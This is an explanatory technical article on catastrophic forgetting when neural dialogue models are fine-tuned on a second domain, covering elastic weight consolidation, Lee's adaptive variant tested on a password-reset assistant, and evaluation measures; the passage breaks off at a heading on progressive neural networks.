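# Catastrophic forgetting in neural dialogue models adapted to a second domain, and the methods used to prevent it

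## How a dialogue model forgets when it is trained on a second domain

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of something it has learned, caused by training it on something else. It happens to dialogue models when developers train a model on one kind of conversation, such as the small talk in film scripts, and then on another, such as technical support. The model improves at support and loses much of its small talk. Developers retrain models this way because starting from scratch takes far more data. Lee (2017), in *Toward Continual Learning for Conversational Agents*, noted that neural systems need thousands of dialogues to learn even simple behaviour, whereas a model that can already converse might need only a few from the new task.

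### A dialogue model as a sequence model

Most neural dialogue models map one sequence of words to another. This design comes from machine translation, where Cho, van Merrienboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, and Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, each joined two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. The first network, the encoder, processes the input, and its last hidden state represents the whole input. The second, the decoder, starts from that state and produces the output one word at a time, with each word depending on the previous ones.

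This approach needs little change to work for conversation. In the simplest version, described in *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019), the model takes one speaker's utterance as input and learns to produce the other speaker's response. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained one model on IT helpdesk chats and another on film subtitles. The helpdesk model could find the solution to a technical problem through conversation. The subtitle model could do simple common-sense reasoning but was often inconsistent.

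Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the human reply in the data becomes more probable. Let x be the conversation so far, y₁, y₂, … the words of the reference reply, and θ all the weights together. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the reference replies:

L(θ) = − Σ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The inner sum runs over the words of one reply, and the outer sum runs over all pairs of conversation and reply in the data. If the reference reply is "try rebooting", and the model gives "try" a probability of 0.2 and then "rebooting" a probability of 0.5, this pair adds −ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 2.3, to the loss. The pair would add nothing if the model gave both words a probability of 1.

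Later systems dropped the separate encoder. Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, used GPT-2, a single network that takes the conversation and the reply as one long sequence. Their loss has the same form, except that it also counts the words of the input. Some dialogue models, such as Lee's, rank a list of candidate replies and pick the best instead of writing one. Forgetting affects all of these designs, because the explanation below doesn't depend on how the network reads the conversation.

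### Source, target and joint training

A domain is a body of conversations with its own topics, vocabulary and style. *Progressive Memory Banks for Incremental Domain Adaptation* (Asghar, Mou and colleagues, 2018) defines each domain by its data set. The source domain is the one the model learns first, and the target domain is the one developers adapt it to afterwards. Fine-tuning continues training on target data from the model's existing weights. Joint training trains one model on data from all domains at once.

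Chen and Liu (2018), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a chapter of their textbook on lifelong machine learning, rate fine-tuning as good on the new task and bad on the old one. They rate joint training as good on both, but it is slow and requires all the earlier data. One could also keep a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each domain, but this takes a lot of storage, and the system needs a way to choose which copy should answer because users seldom say which domain they are in.

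Developers cannot always keep the old data, which may be proprietary or available only for a short time, as Asghar and colleagues point out. A company that builds an assistant for a client may have to return the logs when the contract ends but still want to keep the model. Privacy is another obstacle. Lee's customer-support chats came from real users who typed in their names, email addresses and phone numbers, and Microsoft, Lee's employer, anonymised the logs and did not publish them. Even when all the logs are available, joint training means retraining the whole system each time a domain is added.

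Researchers still run joint training in their experiments as a reference point for what a model could reach with data from every domain. Madotto and colleagues call it a possible upper bound, and fine-tuning on one domain at a time can exceed it on the last domain. When Asghar and colleagues trained a model on five genres of text for a classification task, joint training reached 67.07% accuracy on travel writing, while fine-tuning through the genres one by one, with travel last, reached 68.39%. This is probably because the final stretch of training uses only the last domain. Joint training is harder to beat on the earlier domains.

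### Why fine-tuning erases the source domain

After training on the source domain, the model's weights give a low source loss. Fine-tuning starts from these weights and repeatedly computes the gradient of the target loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Only target examples contribute to this gradient, so training does not penalise a step that improves support dialogue but ruins film dialogue.

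An ordinary network uses the same weights for every reply, so a training step that makes "reboot" more likely after a complaint about a laptop also changes the replies to complaints about a husband. Separate weights for each domain would prevent this. In Lee's formulation, the aim is to minimise the sum of the losses over all tasks without access to the earlier losses, and forgetting occurs when minimising the current loss raises an earlier one.

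A toy model with just two weights, a and b, shows the arithmetic. Let the source loss be 5a² + 0.05b², which is zero at (0, 0), and let training on the source have ended exactly there. Let the target loss be ½(a−1)² + ½(b−1)², which is zero at (1, 1). At the starting point the target loss falls equally fast along a and along b, so fine-tuning moves both weights by the same amount at every step. With a step size of 0.1 the path looks like this:

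| Fine-tuning steps | a and b | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.14 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.01 |
| limit | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |

The source loss has risen from 0 to 5.05, and weight a accounts for 5 of that. The source loss is a hundred times more sensitive to a than to b, but the target loss does not reflect this difference. Moving b to 1 and leaving a unchanged would have raised the source loss by only 0.05 and halved the target loss.

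Joint training finds a compromise of this kind. Minimising the sum of the two losses gives a = 1/11 and b = 10/11, where the source loss is about 0.08 and the target loss about 0.42. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is meant to reach such a point without the source data, by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the source.

### Where the term comes from

Real networks have millions of weights or more, and their loss surfaces are not smooth bowls. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change in the weights radically disrupts what the network had learned. The paper reviews a decade of work that began with an experiment on addition.

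In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it knew them all. Then they trained it on the facts that involve a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. New learning also interferes with old in people, but more gradually. Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal" and then relearn the same nonsense syllables with different adjectives, and the old pairs faded gradually. Roger Ratcliff found catastrophic interference in other networks soon after McCloskey and Cohen did.

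Both papers attributed forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to examples it hasn't seen. A network that changes easily can learn new skills but tends to lose old ones, a trade-off researchers call the stability-plasticity problem.

French also reports McRae and Hetherington's early finding that, if a domain is regular enough, a network first trained on a random sample of it no longer suffers catastrophic interference from later examples, because most of them resemble what it has already learned. Language is fairly regular, and modern pretrained language models have trained on an enormous sample of it, so on this reasoning one might expect them to forget less.

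### Lost, hidden or missing from the vocabulary

The source score can fall for reasons other than lost skill, and vocabulary is the easiest to spot. A recurrent dialogue model chooses each word from a fixed list. Asghar and colleagues used a list of about 27,000 words for film dialogue and one of about 10,000 for support chats about Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A model limited to the film list can't produce a support word such as "grub", the program that starts the machine, however well it has learned the topic. A model switched to the support list would likewise lose film words. Enlarging the list solves this problem.

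A change of style is harder to distinguish from forgetting. A model trained on film dialogue and then on support conversations may respond to a film line by asking for the error message. Its score on film dialogue falls, but the network may still retain the old style. Hetherington and Seidenberg, among the early researchers French reviews, tested for this by measuring savings, which is how much faster a network relearns something than it first learned it. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work showed that networks do not always retain this much.

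In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on text that mixed English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth fine-tuning step, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. When the researchers returned French to the training data before this deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately, but after that point its ability to relearn French dropped significantly.

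In experiments with an artificial grammar, the two stages of forgetting had different causes. The consistent pull of the new data quickly suppresses the old behaviour, and random noise in the weight updates degrades the representations much later. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the slow loss but did not affect the fast one. If that carries over to dialogue, such a penalty could preserve a model's representations of film dialogue and still leave it replying like a helpdesk.

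In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model, on new facts only, and tracked old facts that it had answered correctly before. When the new facts were arbitrary (invented people with randomly assigned employers and home cities), recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training went on, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall kept declining, but most of the old facts were still in the model, since removing a single direction from each weight update brought them back. According to the researchers, recall did not recover during training on products because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shift that hides the old facts keeps helping with the new ones and training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of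 new facts also differ in other ways.

A support domain looks more like the products than the invented people, because its shared style helps the model throughout training. Spontaneous recovery of the source domain therefore seems unlikely in dialogue, although neither team tested dialogue. The user gets a bad reply whether a skill is lost or only hidden, but the difference matters for repairing the model. Palit and colleagues cite earlier findings that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore a hidden skill. The dialogue experiments of Lee, of Asghar and colleagues, and of Madotto and colleagues score only outputs, so a large drop in their scores could mean either that the skill was lost or that it was hidden.

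### How researchers score a dialogue model

Open-ended chat and task-oriented dialogue need different measures. A task-oriented system makes bookings or looks up information, so it has to identify the user's intent (what the user wants done) and fill in slots (details such as a date or a price range). The intent and slot values recorded up to a given turn make up the dialogue state. Perplexity can be computed for any model that assigns probabilities to words.

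| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (higher is better) | Geometric mean of the shares of the reply's single words and of its word pairs that match the reference, with a penalty for short replies | "restart the network service" against "restart the network manager": 3 of 4 words and 2 of 3 pairs match, so √(0.75 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71, or 71 on the usual scale of 100 |
| Word-vector similarity (higher is better) | Cosine of the angle between the average word vector of the reply and that of the reference | "reboot your laptop" and "restart the computer" share no words but score high, because the words have similar vectors |
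| Perplexity (lower is better) | Geometric mean of 1/p over the words of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each word | Two words with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125: √(2 × 8) = 4 |
| Intent accuracy (higher is better) | Share of cases in which the model names the right intent | "I need a room on Friday" should give "book hotel"; 90 right out of 100 is 90% |
| Joint goal accuracy (higher is better) | Share of turns in which the whole dialogue state is right | Area and price right but parking wrong: the turn scores 0 |
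| Slot error rate (lower is better) | Share of required slot values missing from the reply | The reply should give a name, a price and a phone number and omits the phone number: 33% |

Perplexity is e raised to the training loss, the average negative log-likelihood per word. It measures how well the model predicts a reference text, without using any replies the model generates.

BLEU-2 and word-vector similarity are weak tests of conversation because they compare a reply with only one reference. "I'm fine" and "don't ask" are both reasonable answers to "how are you?", but they share no words. Word vectors can match different words with similar meanings, but they discard word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are scored as identical. Asghar and colleagues found that the two measures don't always give the same model the best score, and they describe the evaluation of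 dialogue systems as noisy. Small differences on either measure are therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The task-oriented measures are more reliable because an intent or a slot value is either right or wrong.

### The table of scores

Forgetting is a change over time, so one score per model isn't enough. Researchers who train a model on domains 1 to T in turn test it on every domain after each stage. They write R(i, j) for the score on domain j after training on domain i. Asghar and colleagues published a full table of this kind for their five genres, using a recurrent network that gained extra memory with every new genre. The scores are percentages of correct answers on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

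| After training on | Fiction | Government | Slate magazine | Telephone | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 65.41 | 58.87 | 55.83 | 61.39 | 57.35 |
| + Government | 67.55 | 70.82 | 61.04 | 65.07 | 61.90 |
| + Slate magazine | 67.04 | 71.55 | 63.29 | 64.66 | 63.53 |
| + Telephone | 68.46 | 71.10 | 63.39 | 71.60 | 61.50 |
| + Travel | 69.36 | 72.47 | 63.96 | 69.74 | 68.39 |

The diagonal shows the score on each genre just after the model has trained on it. Entries to the right of the diagonal are scores on genres the model has not yet trained on, and entries below the diagonal are scores on earlier genres after the model has trained on later ones.

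The average score is the mean of the last row, (1/T) Σⱼ R(T, j), which is 68.8% here. The forgetting score for domain j is R(j, j) − R(T, j), the drop from the diagonal to the last row, and researchers usually average it over all domains but the last. The sign flips for measures where lower is better, such as perplexity. The telephone genre lost 1.86 points, while fiction gained 3.95, government 1.65 and Slate 0.67. The average forgetting is therefore about −1.1, which means later training helped the earlier genres on average. Backward transfer, another common measure, is the same average with the opposite sign.

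The forgetting score and the average score need to be read together. A model that did not change at all would have a forgetting score of zero but would be useless on every new domain, like the toy model if it stayed at (0, 0). The average score reveals that failure, but it doesn't distinguish a model that learned a domain and then lost it from one that never learned it. Both scores also depend on when training stops, because performance on the source domain may collapse and then partly recover a few hundred steps later.

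### Three families of remedy

Madotto and colleagues sort the methods for preventing forgetting into three families. Regularisation methods, of which EWC is the best known, add a term to the target loss that penalises moving the weights away from their old values. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of earlier domains into the training data for the new one. Architectural methods give each new domain its own parameters. Progressive neural networks, for example, freeze the old network and add a new column of units beside it.

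## A password-reset assistant: penalising changes to important weights

In 2017 Sungjin Lee, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted a support assistant that could help customers reset a password and also say hello and goodbye. Logs from the company's automated support system covered password resets but contained almost no greetings, because customers reached the system after describing their problem elsewhere. Lee trained a model first on conversations that contained greetings and then on the password logs, with a penalty in the second stage to protect what the model had learned in the first. To Lee's knowledge, nobody had applied continual learning to a conversation system before.

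The penalty is a variant of elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC at the AI company DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and tested it on handwritten digits and Atari games.

### Deriving the penalty

Training a network can be seen as a search for the most probable weights θ given some data D. Bayes' rule gives the logarithm of that probability:

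log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D)

The first term on the right is the training loss with its sign reversed. The second is the prior, which describes how plausible the weights were before training, and the third doesn't depend on the weights at all. Now let the data consist of two independent parts, source data S and target data T. The rule becomes:

log p(θ | S, T) = log p(T | θ) + log p(θ | S) − log p(T | S)

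Only the first term involves the target data, and it is the target loss with its sign reversed. All the information from the source data sits in the middle term. A developer who could store that term exactly could delete the source data and lose nothing. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote the last term as log p(T). Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, corrected this, but the slip is harmless because the term is constant in θ.)

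Storing the middle term exactly is impossible for a real network, so EWC approximates it. Training on the source has ended at weights θ*, where the source loss is at a minimum. The gradient is zero there, so the simplest description of the surface around θ* is a bowl:

−log p(θ | S) ≈ constant + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ*ⱼ)

H holds the second derivatives of the source loss, which measure how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation, and it amounts to assuming that p(θ | S) is a Gaussian centred on the old weights. For a network with a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and estimates it with the Fisher information:

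Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x; θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over source inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. If a small change in a weight strongly alters the probabilities that the model assigns, that weight has high Fisher information. Near a minimum this number matches the second derivative of the loss. It can't be negative, and computing it takes only first derivatives, which ordinary training computes anyway. Putting the pieces together gives the loss that EWC minimises during target training:

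L(θ) = L_T(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. The strength λ sets how much the old domain counts relative to the new one. In the strict derivation, the number of source examples takes the place of λ, because F is an average over examples and the source loss is a sum. Huszár explains that the Gaussian is only a rough approximation when data are finite, and that a tunable λ gives better control over it.

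### The two-weight example again

In the toy model of the previous section, the source loss was 5a² + 0.05b² and plain fine-tuning moved both weights to 1. The importances are the second derivatives of that loss, 10 for a and 0.1 for b. With strength 1, EWC adds ½(10a² + 0.1b²) to the target loss, and the combined loss has its minimum at a = 1/11 and b = 1/1.1.

| Method | a | b | Source loss | Target loss | Sum |
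|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalty, importance 1 for both weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| Equal penalty at its best setting, importance 5.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| EWC | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

EWC reaches exactly the same weights as joint training would, without using any source data. An equal penalty on both weights cannot reach them at any strength, because it must either let weight a move too far or hold weight b back unnecessarily. EWC's result also depends on its strength, λ. At λ = 0.01 the source loss rises to 4.18, and at λ = 100 it stays near zero but the target loss never falls below 0.91.

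EWC matches joint training exactly here only because this bowl lines up with the two axes. Suppose the source loss were 5(a − b)² instead, which is zero whenever the weights are equal. Its second derivatives along a and along b are both 10, so EWC penalises moving either weight and stops at (0.09, 0.09), where the target loss is 0.83. Moving both weights together to (1, 1) would have brought the target loss to zero without raising the source loss. EWC misses this solution because it drops the off-diagonal entries of H, which capture how the two weights jointly affect the source loss.

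Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast between equal and unequal penalties in real networks. They trained one network on several versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the first version. An equal penalty on every weight prevented this but left the network too little freedom to learn the second version. With EWC, it learned the second and retained the first. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, also found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly less efficient learning on new tasks.

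The Atari results were more mixed. An agent trained on ten games with EWC learned to play several of them, but it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. To find out why, the DeepMind team added random noise to the weights of a trained agent. Noise added only in directions that were unimportant according to the Fisher information should not have affected the score, but it lowered the score as much as noise that was merely smaller in the more important directions. They concluded that EWC underestimates how much some weights matter.

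For a third domain, Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe a separate penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights the network had after learning that task. But the weights after the second task already reflect the penalty for the first, so, as Huszár points out, the first task counts twice. A single penalty anchored at the latest weights, with the importances summed over the earlier tasks, avoids this and needs no more storage as domains are added. Lee's formula has this form, although the experiments cover only two domains.

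### What the Fisher information costs to compute

EWC stores each weight's current value, old value and importance. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of training examples. The slow part is averaging over the model's outputs, which takes a separate gradient for every possible output. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, argue that this restricts the exact calculation to models with few possible outputs. A dialogue model with a vocabulary of 27,000 words would need 27,000 gradients for each word of each reply.

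Programmers therefore take shortcuts, and they rarely describe them. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five versions on an image benchmark with five tasks of two classes each, using the best strength for each version:

| How the Fisher information is computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All classes, all training images | 84.91% | 972 s |
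| All classes, 500 images | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One class per image, drawn from the model's predictions | 83.77% | 817 s |
| The correct class only (the "empirical" Fisher) | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Squared gradient of whole batches of 128 images | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

Every version beats plain training by about 14 points or more, and the versions differ by less than two points. The exact calculation on 500 images takes little more computation than the crudest shortcut and is more accurate. The best penalty strength, λ, varies far more between versions. On an easier digit benchmark, the batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a value copied from another paper may be useless.

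### Why Lee changed the importance measure

EWC computes importance at a single point, the final weights. Lee noticed that these importances sometimes came out close to zero when the loss surface around that point was fairly flat. The model then forgets as if there were no penalty.

The loss surface can be flat around a weight because the weight doesn't matter, or because the model is already confident and right. For a model that picks among options, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct option's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that option. If p is 0.6, the squared gradient is 0.16. If p reaches 0.99 after more training, the squared gradient falls to 0.0001, which is 1,600 times smaller. Every importance calculated from the correct answers shrinks by roughly this factor, even though the weights now matter more. The exact definition averages over the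 model's own predictions instead, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With two options, that average falls from 0.24 to 0.0099.

Later work confirmed the complaint. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traced EWC's weak results in image classification to this vanishing gradient. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reported that the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss when the researchers computed the Fisher information after training had converged, so they computed it at the tenth pass through the data instead.

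Lee's remedy starts from the method of Zenke and colleagues, which measures importance along the whole path of training. At every step, each weight receives credit for its share of the fall in the loss, namely the gradient times the weight's movement, with the sign reversed. The importance is the total credit divided by the square of the distance the weight has travelled:

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ζ)

Here ωₖ is the accumulated credit of weight k, Δₖ is its total displacement, and ζ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when a weight has barely moved. The penalty on the next domain is c Σₖ Ωₖ (θₖ − θ*ₖ)², where c sets its strength.

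In the toy model, suppose source training had moved both weights from 1 to 0. Moving a lowered the loss by 5 over a squared distance of 1, so its importance is 5. The importance of b is 0.05. With c = 1 the penalty is 5a² + 0.05b², which is exactly the source loss. Starting from 2 would give the same importances, because moving a would lower the loss by 20 over a squared distance of 4. The gradient is zero at the end of training, so a measure based only on that gradient would have given both weights an importance of zero. The path method also needs no separate pass through the data after training, since training already computes the gradients and the movements.

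This works neatly because the toy loss has the same curvature everywhere. Real losses don't, and Lee argued that credit earned far from the final weights can then mislead. The solution was to let old contributions fade. After each step, both running totals shrink by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1 (no relation to the strength in EWC) before the new step counts:

ωₖ ← λωₖ − gₖΔₖ(t)

Δₖ ← λΔₖ + Δₖ(t)

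Lee called the result adaptive elastic weight consolidation. It falls between the two earlier methods, since it uses more than the last point of training but counts the recent part of the path most heavily.

The decay could bring back the original problem. If a weight hardly moves during a long stretch at the end of training, both totals fade towards zero, ζ dominates the denominator, and the importance falls towards zero. With a decay factor of 0.9, a hundred such steps would multiply the credit by less than 0.00003. Lee doesn't report the decay factor, and trained for 100 passes through the data, long enough for the model to reproduce every training example. The penalty did affect the results, so the importances can't have vanished altogether. Noise in the training steps may have kept the weights moving.

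That noise has a large effect on path-based importance. A training step uses a small batch of examples, whose gradient is the true gradient plus noise. The path-based measure multiplies this noisy gradient by the weight movement it caused, so the noise is squared and adds to the weight's importance even when the true gradient is zero. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, built a version of the measure that consisted only of this error. On a sequence of image tasks, that version reached 75.1% accuracy, against 74.4% for the original measure, 72.5% for a version with the error removed, and 73.1% for ordinary EWC. Benzing also showed that, with the common optimiser Adam, the path-based measure is roughly the square root of the Fisher information.

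Lee also used Adam, with batches of a single example, which give the noisiest gradients. The adaptive measure, collected over the later part of training, was therefore probably also related to the Fisher information.

Path-based importance doesn't reliably outperform EWC. Liu and Chang tested both on long sequences of image classes, and the path-based method had lower final accuracy in 16 of 18 settings. Their repair still measures importance at a single point, as EWC does, but reverses the sign of the model's scores during the calculation, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. On one sequence of 100 image classes, this raised final accuracy from 11.4% to 66.2%. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, found a more general cause of EWC's weakness. EWC weights each old example by the squared size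 of its gradient, so examples that the model fits well barely count, although later training can still erase them. Dividing out this factor raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC on a harder image benchmark, and Wiest's variants also outperformed Liu and Chang's repair.

### The assistant and its training data

Lee's model ranks candidate replies and has no fixed list of them to replace, so the same network can serve any domain. A stack of recurrent networks processes the characters of each word, then the words of each utterance, then the utterances of the conversation in order. The last network produces a vector s of 256 numbers that represents the conversation so far. The same utterance encoder turns each candidate reply into a vector a. The candidate's score is sᵀMa, where M is a matrix of trained weights, and a softmax turns the scores of all candidates into probabilities. In training,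 the model had to pick the true reply from ten candidates, nine of them random distractors.

The experiments used these data sets:

| Data set | Dialogues | Average exchanges per dialogue | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 10 | 2 | Openings and closings that Lee wrote |
| Human chats | 746 | 12.8 | Customers and Microsoft support staff on password problems |
| Password logs, training | 520 | 1.9 | Customers and the automated support system |
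| Password logs, test | 184 | 2.0 | The same kind of conversation |
| Password logs with greetings, test | 184 | 4.0 | The test logs, each with an opening and a closing from the greetings set |

The human chats cover a wide range of problems. In one, the agent asks for a name, an email address, the operating system and the error message, then passes the customer to phone support. The password logs are short and came from a system built on hand-written rules. Where the system had answered wrongly, Lee substituted the right reply and discarded the rest of the conversation, since nobody could know how the customer would have responded to the corrected reply.

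The source domain was the greetings in one experiment and the human chats in the other, and the target domain was the password logs in both. Lee compared a model trained on the target from scratch, a model trained on the source and then fine-tuned on the target (plain transfer), and a model trained the same way as the second but with the adaptive penalty at strength c = 0.01. The target training sets had one to five examples.

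### Results

With the ten greeting dialogues as the source, the percentages of correct choices were:

| Target examples | Password test: scratch | Transfer | Penalty | Test with greetings: scratch | Transfer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 35.8 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 49.7 |
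| 5 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 27.9 | 22.8 | 51.1 |

On password questions alone, the three models score about the same, though with five examples the penalty lowers the score by two to three points. On the test with greetings, the penalised model scores 51.1%, against 22.8% for plain transfer and 27.9% for the model without transfer, which had never been trained on a greeting. Lee describes plain transfer's score as falling steadily as target examples are added, but in the table it moves between 22% and 24% with no clear trend, while the other two models improve.

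Forgotten greetings explain only part of the low scores. Openings and closings make up half of the exchanges in the longer test, so a model that got all of them wrong but answered the password questions as well as before should still score about 31%, if every reply counts equally. Training from scratch and plain transfer both score below that, so the added greetings must also have made some answers to the password questions worse. Lee notes that unseen turns can badly disturb neural dialogue models. The test therefore partly measures whether unexpected greetings disrupt a model's other answers.

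With the human chats as the source, the results were:

| Target examples | Password test: scratch | Transfer | Penalty | Test with greetings: scratch | Transfer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 16.7 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 25.6 | 54.9 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 27.2 | 57.7 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 27.4 | 57.8 | 73.0 |

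Plain transfer now does far better, scoring 57.8% against 27.4% for a model trained from scratch, and the penalty raises the score to 73.0%. If the password questions were as easy with greetings as without, these figures would mean that the penalised model handled about 82% of the openings and closings correctly and plain transfer about 51%. Lee attributes the stronger transfer to the breadth of the human chats, which produce a more general model that training on a new domain doesn't overwrite so easily. The penalty lowered the score on the password test by one point.

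### How much the experiment shows

The second experiment is better evidence because its human chats didn't include lines from the source dialogues, so the model had to carry over something more general. In the first, the openings and closings in the test came from the same ten dialogues that served as the source, so a model could do well by remembering those lines. Lee made that data set to show forgetting clearly, but it is an odd practical case, since anyone could keep ten dialogues and mix them into the target training.

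The evidence for forgetting in the second experiment is indirect. Lee didn't report how well either source model handled greetings before target training began, so we can't calculate a forgetting score. Plain transfer's score rises with every added example, from 44.6% to 57.8%. Lee infers forgetting because the penalised model's lead over it grows from 5 points to 15. Gradual forgetting could explain that, but the penalty may simply have helped the model learn the new domain in a way that tolerates greetings better. Lee also measured the old skill only through greetings and closings. The final model wasn't tested on held-out human chats, so we don't know whether it could still ask for an operating system or an error message.

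Five training examples is very few when 520 dialogues were available. Which five the model gets could matter a lot, but Lee doesn't say how many times the experiments were run. The longer test has about 730 replies, so chance in the test set alone would move a score by around two points. The gaps of 15 and 28 points are far larger than that, but the differences of one to three points on the password test are not, so they are weak evidence of how much the penalty hurts performance there. Forgetting usually gets worse with longer training on more target data, and the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would still work with all 520 dialogues.

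The best value for the penalty strength, c, is also uncertain. If the path calculation were exact, c = 1 would weigh the two domains equally. Noise inflates the importances, so Zenke and colleagues used smaller values, choosing 0.1 for one image benchmark after a search on held-out data. Lee set c to 0.01 and assumed that no development data would exist to tune it, which is realistic for a company starting a new bot with a handful of dialogues. A different value might have given a better or worse trade-off between greetings and passwords. Outside researchers can't rerun the experiment because the data are private.

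The largest gap is in the comparisons. Lee proposed the decay because the Fisher information sometimes failed and because the undecayed path could be misleading, but the tables omit ordinary EWC, the undecayed method, an equal penalty on all weights, and joint training. The results therefore suggest that some penalty helps a small ranking model keep its polite conversational behaviour, but they don't show whether the adaptive version is better than the methods it modifies.

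The study remained a technical report, and Lee presented a follow-up, *Accumulating Conversational Skills using Continual Learning* (2018), at a workshop on spoken language technology. Few others took up the problem at first. *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still described continual learning as having barely touched task-oriented dialogue. Asghar and colleagues did test ordinary EWC on dialogue in 2018, but it performed poorly compared with adding memory to the network, although the same kind of penalty had worked in machine translation.

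## From film dialogue to Ubuntu support: adding capacity for the new domain

EWC keeps a network at its original size, so the weights it holds in place for the old domain are largely unavailable to the new one. The alternative is to add weights for each new domain. Asghar and colleagues tried this on a chatbot trained on film scripts and then adapted to Ubuntu technical support. They compared DeepMind's progressive neural networks, a wider hidden state, and a memory bank of their own design. They presented a revised version of their 2018 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

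Nabiha Asghar had already seen forgetting in an earlier chatbot, described in the doctoral thesis *Emotion-Aware and Human-Like Autonomous Agents* (Asghar, 2019). The bot offered its user several replies, then trained on the one the user picked or on a better one the user typed in. When each correction changed the weights a lot, the bot adopted the new reply at once, but the quality of its answers dropped. The thesis proposes the memory bank as a way to avoid this.

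The film data contained about 220,000 message-reply pairs. For the support domain, the researchers kept only 15,000 pairs from Ubuntu chat logs, 9,000 of them for training, to mimic having to adapt a model quickly with little data. The encoder and decoder were recurrent networks with 1,024 hidden units each. Both had gates, learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the hidden state changes at each word. The researchers wanted a single model that could answer any message without being told which domain it belonged to.

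### Progressive neural networks

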